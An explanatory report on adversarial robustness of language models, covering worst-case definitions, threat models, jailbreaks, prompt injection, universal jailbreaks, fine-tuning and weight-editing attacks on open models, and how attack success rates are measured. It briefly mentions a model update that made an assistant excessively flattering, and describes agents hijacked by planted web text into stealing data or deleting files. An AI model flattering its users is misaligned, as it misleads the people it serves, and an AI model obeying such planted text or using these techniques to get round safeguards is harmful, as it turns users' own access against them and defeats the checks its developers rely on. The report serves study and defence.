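# Adversarial robustness as a condition for deploying language models: what it means and how it is assessed

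## What does adversarial robustness mean for a language model?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a language model, or the system built around it, avoids behavior its developer does not want, even on the worst inputs that an attacker with specified resources can find. Such behavior includes explaining how to make a nerve agent, writing ransomware or sending a user's private files to a stranger. An attacker is anyone who deliberately searches for inputs that cause unwanted behavior.

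A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, after which it will continue a dangerous document about as readily as a harmless one. They then train it on example answers and human ratings so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them. This refusal training is one of several safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026) also has safety classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and responses and block those they score as harmful. Anthropic also monitors use after the fact and controls who gets access.

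Attacks on a deployed system come in two main forms, distinguished by who the attacker is. The first is a jailbreak, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as a prompting attack by the system's own user, meant to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. The second is a prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in a web page or an email, and the planted text steers the user's assistant when it reads them. The user is often the victim. NIST traces this weakness to the way a language model receives its instructions and its data together, as a single run of text. Databases had a similar flaw for decades, and could run text from a website form as a command.

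Sources define these terms differently. NIST calls the third-party attack "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override an application's built-in instructions. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, uses "jailbreak" for changes to the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) as well as for prompting. Someone who can edit the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, so it matters whether a claim of robustness covers attackers with that access.

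### Average behaviour and worst-case behaviour

A low average failure rate does not show that a model is robust to attackers, because they can choose prompts that work. Suppose a model wrongly complies with one in a thousand harmful requests from people who make no special effort, which would be a respectable error rate for many products. An attacker who finds a wording that works can send it again, reuse it for other topics, or post it on a forum. The failure rate this attacker faces is the model's rate on that one prompt, which may be close to 100%.

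The same gap opens up between attack techniques. Say a tester tries a hundred of them, ninety-nine never work and one always does. The average success rate is 1%. The worst-case success rate is 100%, and the second figure is the one that describes what a competent attacker gets. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, keeps the two apart formally. It defines a vulnerability index as an average over inputs and attacks, and defines adversarial robustness separately as

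AdvRobustness(f) = 1 − sup over a ∈ 𝔄 of Risk(a, f)

where f is the model, 𝔄 is the family of admissible attacks, and Risk(a, f) is the expected damage from attack a, scaled to run from 0 to 1. "Sup" (supremum) means, near enough, the largest value any attack in the family reaches. The whole weight of the formula rests on 𝔄. Maloyan lists what an evaluator has to settle before the family means anything: what the attacker knows about the model, how many queries they may send, and how much computation and time they have.

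### The definition from image classification

Researchers worked out the worst-case idea for image classifiers well before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots. They had noticed that tiny changes to a picture, too small for a person to see, could make an accurate classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the problem into a single expression. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on picture x with correct label y. The adversarial version looks for weights that solve

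minimise over θ: E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula's inner maximum, the attacker takes a picture x and adds whichever change δ from an allowed set S produces the largest loss. E is the average of that loss over pictures and their labels. In the outer minimum, the developer trains the classifier to resist such attacks by choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible.

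The set S usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than some small ε. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 as the typical bound, which lets the attacker shift each pixel's brightness by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A photograph of a cat altered by that much still plainly shows a cat. The bound is useful because it keeps the right answer the same, so any change of label is a mistake by the classifier.

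This definition was useful for two reasons. First, if the loss stays small even at the inner maximum, no attack in S can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Second, a computer can approximate the inner maximum. The standard method calculates which direction of change in the pixels raises the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the picture back inside the ε limit and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of five example pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that the search was getting close to the true worst case.

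Even so, their best networks correctly classified only 46% of small colour photographs under the strongest attacks they tried, compared with more than 89% of handwritten digits. Eight years later, Rando and colleagues described the problem of resisting bounded changes to pixels as still largely unsolved.

### Why that definition does not carry over to text

The robustness formula used for image classifiers needs a set of allowed changes S, a loss L and a correct label y, all of which are hard to specify for a chatbot.

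An attack on a language model need not be a small change to an input. A jailbreak can be a long story, a conversation that escalates over twenty turns, or a request in a language that the refusal training barely covered. Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost always leave the search space unbounded, since any input might draw out a violation. Maloyan defines small changes to text by counting swapped tokens (one to five), by counting insertions, deletions and substitutions (one to ten), or by measuring how far the meaning moves according to an embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers. But he also observes that prompt injections need not be small by any of these measures, and that the distance in meaning depends on which embedding model one picks. A guarantee against small changes would cover typing errors and light paraphrase, but not a jailbreak written as a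 long story. A user who is jailbreaking a chatbot has no reason to keep the changes small, because there is nobody to hide the prompt from.

Attacks on language models can also involve altering the model itself. An attacker is not allowed to retrain an image classifier, since anyone could train it to misclassify images. But someone who wants forbidden information from a language model does not care whether the altered model still performs well on other tasks, so Rando and colleagues count retraining and removing parts of the network among the attacks that researchers now have to consider.

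The worst-case definition also needs a loss, which is hard to specify for a chatbot. An image classifier has one task and fails when it gives a wrong label, whereas a chatbot has no single task, and its developers aim for broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody has written down as a function to maximise or minimise. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) set out the general form of the definition and show where it fails. The evaluator looks for the permitted input x̃ that moves the model's output furthest from its output on the original input x. For a classifier, this distance is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes. There is no accepted distance for free text, since two answers can share almost every word even when only one contains the crucial dangerous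 step.

Researchers can check a robustness test for image classifiers by letting the attacker change pixels without limit. Such an attacker can always win by replacing the whole picture with another one, so if a defence seems to survive, the test is broken. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not transfer to language models, because unconstrained attacks on them still needed considerable manual work to succeed as of early 2025. A failed attack on a chatbot might therefore mean that the chatbot is robust or that the attacker was not very good, and there is no easy way to tell which.

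Deciding whether an output is harmful is the hardest part, because the answer depends on the context and on who is judging. Schwinn and colleagues describe a grey area between a clear refusal and an explicitly harmful answer, where the model agrees to help but gives wrong advice. Rando and colleagues add that people without expert training struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would produce a working one. They also raise a case that complicates any definition, in which a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, so the output is harmful but the user gains nothing from it.

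Rando and colleagues also report the opposing argument that resisting jailbreaks might be conceptually simpler than resisting altered images, since a language model only has to avoid a certain behaviour in every context, whereas an image classifier must still be able to give every label when it is correct. This argument has some force when the content is forbidden for everybody, such as the production steps for a nerve agent, but much less in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases of exploit development and penetration testing differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and the text of a request may reveal neither.

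Both research groups recommend returning to smaller problems. Schwinn and colleagues want benchmarks that test one kind of harm at a time, whereas a single score now often combines copyright, toxicity and fairness. Rando and colleagues want formal sub-problems that could serve the purpose the pixel bound once served. They accept, though, that it is worth showing that a real system can be broken even when nobody can define the harm precisely.

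### A working definition

A usable definition for language models keeps the focus on the worst case but drops the requirement that changes to the input be small. It starts with what counts as a single successful attack. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) begin with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker transforms it into a different prompt, the model responds, and a judge decides whether the response fulfils the original request. The judge does this without seeing the transformed prompt, because its wording may have changed past recognition.

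Put that together with Maloyan's maximum and four things need stating: a set of harmful goals G, the inputs X that the attacker may use, a budget B, and a judge J. Then

Risk = the maximum, over all strategies that use only inputs in X and cost no more than B, of the expected share of goals in G for which J counts the response as a success

Robustness = 1 − Risk

A strategy here is a whole procedure, which may include reading a refusal, rewriting the prompt, trying again or switching to another technique, so the definition already assumes an attacker who can adapt. Giving the attacker a larger budget or a wider choice of inputs cannot lower the risk, because every earlier strategy is still available.

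It also follows that a test can only give a lower bound on the risk, because evaluators try some strategies and the definition covers all of them. If a red team (people hired to attack a system to find its faults) succeeds on 5% of goals, the risk is at least 5%, and it may be 90%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports tests of four leading models against combinations of fixed jailbreak techniques, excluding every method that searches against the live target. The paper states that meeting its standard does not guarantee a secure model, while failing it shows that the model lags behind the state of the art.

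Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, another survey, describe every measured result as a bundle of model, attack, defence, dataset and judge, and write that "changing any element changes the security question". That sounds pedantic until one sees how easily the verdict flips. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, with a version of it that had received extra safety training, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. They used 200 harmful requests and allowed each attack ten steps. The figures are attack success rates, the share of requests on which the attack worked:

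| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a suffix, guided by the model's own gradients | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting of the prompt by a second language model | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |

Someone who ran only the first attack would conclude that the safety training had made the model much worse. Someone who ran only the second would conclude that it had helped a lot. By the working definition, an attacker who may choose among all three reaches at least 98% on the original and at least 83% on the safety-trained version, so the training helped a little and neither model is robust. (Ten steps is also a small budget, and with more of them these figures could only go up.)

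The attacker's budget and goals matter just as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues illustrate the effect of budget with two models, one that complies with a request immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. The attack success rate is 100% for both if ten tries are allowed, but zero for the second if only one is. Goals matter because a model's safeguards can be harder to break for some requests than for others. In an example from *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI talk, testers took about five hours to break one model's safeguards for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A claim that this model is robust therefore has to specify the type of misuse.

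Rando and colleagues report that many automated judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. If a model responds to a request for a poison with two paragraphs of vague chemistry, such a judge would fail it, but a judge that checks for usable instructions would pass it. When Hong and colleagues had one judge rescore the same outputs using a different description of the target behaviour, the measured attack success rate changed.

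### The model, the system and some neighbouring ideas

The definition applies to a bare model or to a complete product, and the two can differ greatly in robustness. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A prompt that defeats the model's refusal training defeats it in both. In Fable 5, that prompt must also get past the classifiers, so an attack may jailbreak the model without getting past the product's safeguards.

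A system can also be more vulnerable than the model inside it because, as NIST notes, the application a company builds on the model can open new routes of attack. Strangers can't send text to a model that only chats with its user, but if the model can also read an inbox and browse the web, anyone who can send an email or publish a page can put text in front of it.

Robustness is different from alignment, which concerns whether the model's aims and ordinary behaviour are what they should be. Schwinn and colleagues criticise common benchmarks for conflating the two. In their example, some benchmarks count word-for-word reproduction of copyrighted text as a security failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it, and those models will do it when simply asked. For these models, a bad score reflects a design decision rather than a successful attack. Evaluators can avoid this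 confusion by also reporting how often the model complies with plain requests.

A model's attack success rate can be low because the model isn't capable enough to follow the attacks. Hong and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to six commercially hosted models and five smaller open-weight ones, first plainly and then under attack. The attacks turned safe answers into harmful ones at nearly the same rate in both groups, 20.4% for the hosted models and 21.2% for the open ones. But on 20.3% of prompts, the open models answered the plain harmful request and then failed to give a harmful answer once an attack had rewritten it, compared with 4.2% for the hosted models. In some of these cases, the rewritten request was too convoluted for the model to follow. That kind of protection will probably fade as models get better at reading difficult prompts.

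Reliability, which means giving correct and consistent answers in ordinary use, is related to adversarial robustness but does not guarantee it. Maloyan shows why a model can be easy to attack even if its outputs hardly change under small edits to the prompt. The usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When it is small, the chance of a forbidden output can change only a little in absolute terms, but it can still multiply many times over if it started near zero. For example, a divergence of about 0.01 is enough to raise the chance from one in a million to one in a hundred. This would barely change a stability score, but an attacker with an automated script would then need only about a hundred tries.

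A model that refuses every request is perfectly robust by the working definition but useless, as Rando and colleagues point out. Any robustness figure should therefore come with a measure of how much the safeguards hinder honest users, chiefly the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that they block. Developers knowingly accept some false positives. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that it knows are probably benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls the extra blocked requests a safety margin, and says that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, expecting users to find this frustrating.

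### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic also says that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. If that is right, a report of a jailbreak is not very informative unless it describes what the jailbreak unlocked. The company classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a response that the classifiers should have blocked, but the content falls within the safety margin or the ambiguous zone next to it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only a specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak uses one technique to unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

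The scheme is sensible, but the developer usually decides where the margin ends and harm begins. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that, shortly after Fable 5 came out, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Two parties can agree on what a transcript says and still disagree about whether it shows a jailbreak, if they draw the line between margin and harm in different places.

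The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks can be stated mathematically. In the image formula, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different change for each picture. The working definition likewise lets a strategy use a different prompt for each goal. Suppose there are ten harmful goals and ten prompts, each of which unlocks a different goal. An attacker who has all ten prompts always succeeds, so the risk is 100%, even though each prompt alone works for only 10% of the goals. Searching for a universal jailbreak moves the maximum outside the average, so the attacker must commit to one technique, which is judged by how many goals it can reach alone.

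Universality matters because serious misuse tends to take many steps. A person trying to build a weapon has many questions, some of which will arise only when something goes wrong. Finding a new jailbreak for each question is slow and gives the developer more chances to notice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its tests, describes a universal jailbreak as a "reusable key", in contrast to a lucky one-off.

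There is no agreed threshold for how many harmful requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* uses the term for jailbreaks that work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries, but gives no threshold. NIST calls an attack universal when it works on a range of separate queries, and transferable when it works on models other than the one it was developed on.

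Under FAR.AI's rule, a technique that works on 76% of explosives requests and on nothing else is universal, while one that works on 70% of requests in all five domains is not, though most people would fear the second more. Most of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's random search found worked in only one domain, so requiring success in two or three would have cut the count sharply. A jailbreak with a 75% success rate also leaves up to a quarter of the requests unanswered. If those include the one step that the attacker cannot manage alone, the jailbreak is less useful than the word "universal" implies, unless a second technique supplies that step.

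The danger of a jailbreak also depends on more than its breadth. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores four factors: breadth, capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have), the effort needed to turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. If the capability gain is zero, the finding counts as informational regardless of the other factors. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when by assumption no other tool could, would have scored as serious. The same jailbreak producing the same output would score zero today, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

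## What can the attacker know, see and change?

The working definition of robustness leaves the evaluator to decide which inputs an attacker may use and what resources they have. The evaluator sets these limits in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. NIST classifies attacks by similar criteria. For a company-hosted model, it also matters which parts of the input the attacker can write and how likely the provider is to notice the attacker.

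These six things can vary independently. For example, an attacker can know everything about a defence but have no access to the model, or have the model's weights but no access to anyone's inbox. The attacker's goal determines what counts as success, such as obtaining a recipe for a toxin or a stranger's password.

### Access to the model

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences and defined three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the weights, can see the model's internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change any value the model computes. At the middle level, the attacker can only send inputs but sees the score the model gives each possible next token. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text.

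Token probabilities help an attacker measure progress even when attempts fail. If two wordings of a request are both refused, an attacker who sees only text can't tell which came closer to working. One who sees token probabilities may find that the second wording made a refusal slightly less likely, and can build on it. Hong and colleagues call this middle level of access gray-box.

White-box access gave attackers a far greater advantage in image classification than it does with text. Gradients describe smooth changes, but tokens are discrete, so the search must repeatedly move from the point the gradient suggests to the nearest real token. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best-known method of this kind takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. They generally recommend methods that work directly on the text instead. Of the 34 jailbreak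 methods that Xu and colleagues tabulate, 28 need only query access to the target, so attackers can still use most of them when the weights are private.

An attacker who can reach a model only through its provider can't change the weights, unless the provider sells fine-tuning access. Some providers let customers upload example conversations and train a private copy of the hosted model on them. The customer then alters the weights without seeing them. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which ten harmful question-and-answer pairs were enough to make a model give harmful responses. Providers can screen the uploads, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes ways around the screening, such as mixing a small share of harmful examples into a harmless dataset. Because the provider still runs the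 altered copy, it can also use classifiers to check the copy's inputs and outputs, or close the account.

### Holding a copy of the weights

A provider loses all of those options once someone else has the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that when a developer publishes the weights, users can switch off the input and output filters and fine-tune the refusals away, and nobody can monitor what they do or ban them for it. The developer also can't recall the model. When OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

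Researchers have tried to build models that resist tampering, often by training them against simulated attacks. They usually measure success by how many steps of harmful fine-tuning a safeguard withstands, where each step is one small update to the weights. Papers that introduce a defence often report thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the best defences, they last only several hundred.

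Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack to find the settings that did the most damage. They counted only results in which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, since a badly damaged model is little use to a criminal. Every model was highly vulnerable to at least one attack. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model helps with harmful requests, the worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21.

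A newer defence, PATCHER, adapts the min-max formula from image classification by applying the attacker's change δ to the weights instead of the picture. The defender simulates a long run of harmful fine-tuning, records how the weights changed, and trains the model to answer safely even with that change added. Reusing each recorded change for many updates keeps the compute needed for long simulated attacks manageable. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports an attack success rate of 18% after tampering, compared with 56% for plain supervised fine-tuning. But when the attacker used a different harmful dataset, the rates on the same benchmark were 71% for PATCHER and 76% for plain fine-tuning. Defenders should plan for the second result because the attacker chooses the dataset.

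Some attackers won't need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested SEAM and TAR, two defences against harmful fine-tuning. Their most effective attack edits the weights to suppress an internal signal associated with refusal. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it raised the success rate against SEAM from 2% to 73% on one benchmark and from 0% to 96% on another. The attack was less effective against TAR, where the rates rose from 5% to 26% and from 4% to 62%. These figures count a request as broken if any of 96 attack settings worked, which makes the attack look stronger, though ten well-chosen settings recovered about 85% of the effect on average. Both defences left the harmful knowledge in the model and protected only against extracting it by fine-tuning.

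In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about dual-use biology (work that could help with either medicine or weapons). They filtered documents on the subject from the training text and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times better than the earlier defences they compared, and they saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

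This is the most encouraging result on tampering so far, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. A second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of such material, helped with that. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find by searching, the model adds little.

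It is also unclear how well filtering will work beyond the cases tested. The tests used exam-style questions on relatively harmless biology as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter training data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and they leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since the two share much of the same knowledge. They also doubt that the number of training steps is a good measure of how hard an attack is in practice, because even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle for attackers, but nobody has established how big. For now, an evaluator should assume that anyone who holds the weights can extract nearly all the knowledge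 in the model.

### Knowledge of the defence

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy stole it. Only the key needs to stay secret, and a key is easy to change. Security researchers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

One reason is that designs leak and are hard to replace. Schwinn and colleagues note that a system relying on obscurity is wholly at risk once somebody uncovers the secret. Another reason is that outsiders can't report flaws in something they can't examine. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, add that owners may be slower to fix flaws that nobody else can see.

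Park and Park also turned the argument into a game-theoretic model. Hackers choose which systems to examine. Good hackers report any flaw they find, and bad hackers exploit it, which usually pays better. Examining an open system is free, but examining a closed one has a cost. That cost deters the hackers with the least to gain, who tend to be the good ones, so a bad hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes a fairly large number of hackers, including at least some good ones who can examine open systems for free.

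How well this carries over to chatbots is debatable, because the model assumes that reporting a flaw leads to a fix. Timm and colleagues observe that providers patch the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks, but the underlying mechanism often still works in a new prompt. If a report gets only one wording blocked, openness brings less benefit than the proof suggests. Openness in Park and Park's sense also includes paying researchers and promising not to sue them, and a company can do both without publishing the details of its classifiers.

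Secrecy slows attackers down, as Park and Park concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). They distinguish secrecy as the main protection, which Kerckhoffs warned against, from secrecy as one measure among many. The second use is easier to justify for a hosted service than it was for a cipher machine, which the enemy could capture and study at leisure. An attacker can learn about a hosted classifier only by sending it requests, which the provider can log. The provider can also replace the classifier overnight without telling anyone.

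Nasr and colleagues tested how much secrecy helps MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden dummy task. It raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same action in both runs, since such an action probably came from planted text. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its full design. Secrecy therefore helped, cutting the attacker's success rate by a fifth, but the defence still failed about three times in four.

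This suggests testing a defence against people who know how it works, as Nasr and colleagues urge companies to do, and then treating secrecy as a way to delay attackers. The developer should have to show how long that delay lasts.

### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker can also use a transfer attack, in which they search for a prompt that works on an open-weight model (the surrogate) and send only the finished prompt to the closed target model. On the surrogate, they can use gradients and make as many attempts as their hardware allows. The prompt can also work on the target if the two models share a weakness, which is plausible when both were trained on similar text and similar examples of refusal. Hong and colleagues describe another use of surrogates, in which the attacker estimates from the surrogate what the target will refuse and so needs fewer queries to the target.

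An attack that works on one leading model may fail completely on another. In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues tried 500 combinations of known techniques, assembled by experts and not tailored to any particular model. They counted 385 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5, 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results give a rough idea of how well ready-made attacks transfer between current models, although the attacks were not optimised on a surrogate model.

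Classifiers are one likely obstacle to transferring an attack from an open model to a closed one. A prompt optimised against an open model without classifiers has not been tested against the closed model's classifiers, and the attacker can't practise getting past them without building a stand-in for them too. Transfer still takes computing time, but it helps the attacker stay hidden, because the provider sees only the last few prompts of a very long search.

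### Which parts of the input the attacker writes

Different people write different parts of a model's input, which Timm and colleagues divide into layers:

- the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the model trusts more than a user's messages
- the conversation history
- the user's main message
- tool definitions and the results that tools return
- follow-up messages, which the user sends after the first answer

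Someone typing into a chat window writes only their own messages and can shape the conversation history only by sending them. A customer who connects software through the provider's API (application programming interface) can usually also write the system prompt and tool definitions, and may be able to submit a made-up history in which the model has already agreed to similar requests. Some services also let the customer write the opening words of the model's answer. Xu and colleagues exclude this from their threat model, so a defence that did well in their tests could still fail on a service that allows it.

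An attacker who uses prompt injection usually controls only one tool result and never sees the text around it. They usually don't know what the user asked for and may not see the reply. This is close to what Schwinn and colleagues call no-box access, where the attacker knows nothing about the model and cannot query it directly.

An attacker who plants an injection gains the use of somebody else's permissions, so the user, who is the adversary in a jailbreak, is the victim here. The user asks for something ordinary, such as moving a meeting, and the planted text causes the assistant to use its access to their accounts against them. Nasr and colleagues list stealing private data, deleting files and sending unauthorised emails as typical aims.

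A safeguard against injections therefore can't rely on spotting dangerous subjects. A request for nerve agent instructions is suspicious whoever makes it, but deleting a file is fine if the user wants it gone. One successful injection in tests by Nasr and colleagues presented a deletion as routine company record-keeping. The researchers concluded that detectors could not catch such text without blocking many more harmless documents. Penalties also differ, because banning the account stops a jailbreaker but punishes the victim of an injection.

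### Budget and exposure

An attacker's resources include attempts, time, money, computing power and skill. Researchers disagree about how tightly to limit them. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they would not consider a defence truly computationally secure if a cluster of chips could beat it in a day. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, instead ask how much effort the safeguards add. Their attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, who spends over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

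Assuming an attacker with unlimited resources is the better way to test whether a defence is sound. Assuming a novice's resources is more useful to a company deciding whether to release a product it can't make unbreakable, as long as novices are the main worry. Novices can also use universal jailbreaks that experts have published, which takes almost no skill. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having their red team keep searching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks after release.

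Skill made a large difference in FAR.AI's tests. When a program combined known techniques at random, 63 of 1,000 combinations (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the combinations that experts built from the same pool of techniques. The random search still cost only about $58 per universal jailbreak found on that model.

A hosted service can make repeated attempts more expensive by banning accounts. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability q. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

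p / (p + q − pq)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and there are no bans, a persistent attacker will eventually succeed, after 1,000 attempts on average. If each attempt also has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, the chance of success falls to about 9% per account, and the attacker needs about eleven accounts on average. That is a minor nuisance if opening an account takes two minutes and an email address, but a serious obstacle if each account needs a separate verified identity.

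Clymer and colleagues propose measuring this obstacle in hours. Red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test, but whenever the service would have banned an account, the evaluator adds the time needed to get another. A second red team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The paper describes a hypothetical developer, so it gives no figures for any real service. Clymer and colleagues also suggest separately testing rapid patching, in a service that retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

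All of this depends on the provider noticing the attack. An attacker can try 256,000 nearly identical prompts on their own hardware, but the same search is easy to notice on the provider's servers. It is harder to spot if the attacker spreads the prompts over hundreds of accounts, and a prompt developed on another model may work on the first try. Logs can still help the provider find the attack and patch the weakness after the attacker has had some answers.

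### One model, four attackers

Imagine a hosted assistant with refusal training, classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and account bans. It can also act as an agent that browses the web and handles the user's email. Four attackers might set the dials as follows:

| | Curious user | Funded team with API access | Author of a planted web page | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | See whether it will break a rule | Get sustained help with a forbidden project | Steal users' data | Use everything the model knows |
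| Knowledge of the defence | Forum posts | Published research and the results of probing | Perhaps the published design | Whatever they can learn from the weights |
| Access | Text only | Text, perhaps token scores or fine-tuning | None | Full, including changes to the weights |
| Control over input | Own messages | Nearly every layer | Part of one tool result | Everything |
| Budget | An evening | Months, experts and surrogate models | As many pages as they can publish | A few hours of computing |
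| Exposure | One account | Logs, bans and identity checks | No account to ban | None once they have a copy |

A fixed set of known jailbreaks is a fair approximation of what the curious user will try. If the assistant blocks nearly all of them in testing, it is robust enough for this threat.

The same test is weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against the funded team, which will study the refusals and design a new attack. To assess that threat, the evaluator needs skilled attackers who know how the safeguards work and have weeks to try to break them. The evaluator should also count bans and logging as protection here, because they mean the team loses more from each failed attempt.

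Neither test covers a web page in which the attacker has planted instructions. For that case, the evaluator has to measure how often an agent follows those instructions while doing an ordinary task for someone else. A low rate can still be serious, because the attacker doesn't need a particular victim. If the injection works on one visit in a thousand and the agents of 50,000 users each visit the page once, about 50 people lose their data.

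An attacker who holds the weights can bypass the classifiers and bans, and can probably remove the refusal training quickly. The only remaining defenses are the developer's choice of what to leave out of the training data and the security meant to prevent the theft. This attacker differs from the other three in more than strength. Hong and colleagues describe altering a model as a distinct threat, and a stolen copy doesn't by itself give anyone access to a customer's email. But the copy is an ideal surrogate for the hosted assistant, so the attacker can practice jailbreaks and injections on it without sending the assistant any queries.

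## How is robustness measured?

Evaluators usually report robustness as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. The rate depends on what they count as one attack. Suppose they try each of 100 harmful goals ten times, and the model complies on 30 of the 1,000 attempts, spread across 12 goals. The success rate is 3% per attempt but 12% per goal, because a goal counts as reached if any of its ten attempts works. A per-goal rate should therefore come with the number of attempts allowed per goal, usually written k.

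Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that mean different things. They liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a problem that adding patients would not fix. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the definition of success, the range of goals and the conditions of the attack. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately.

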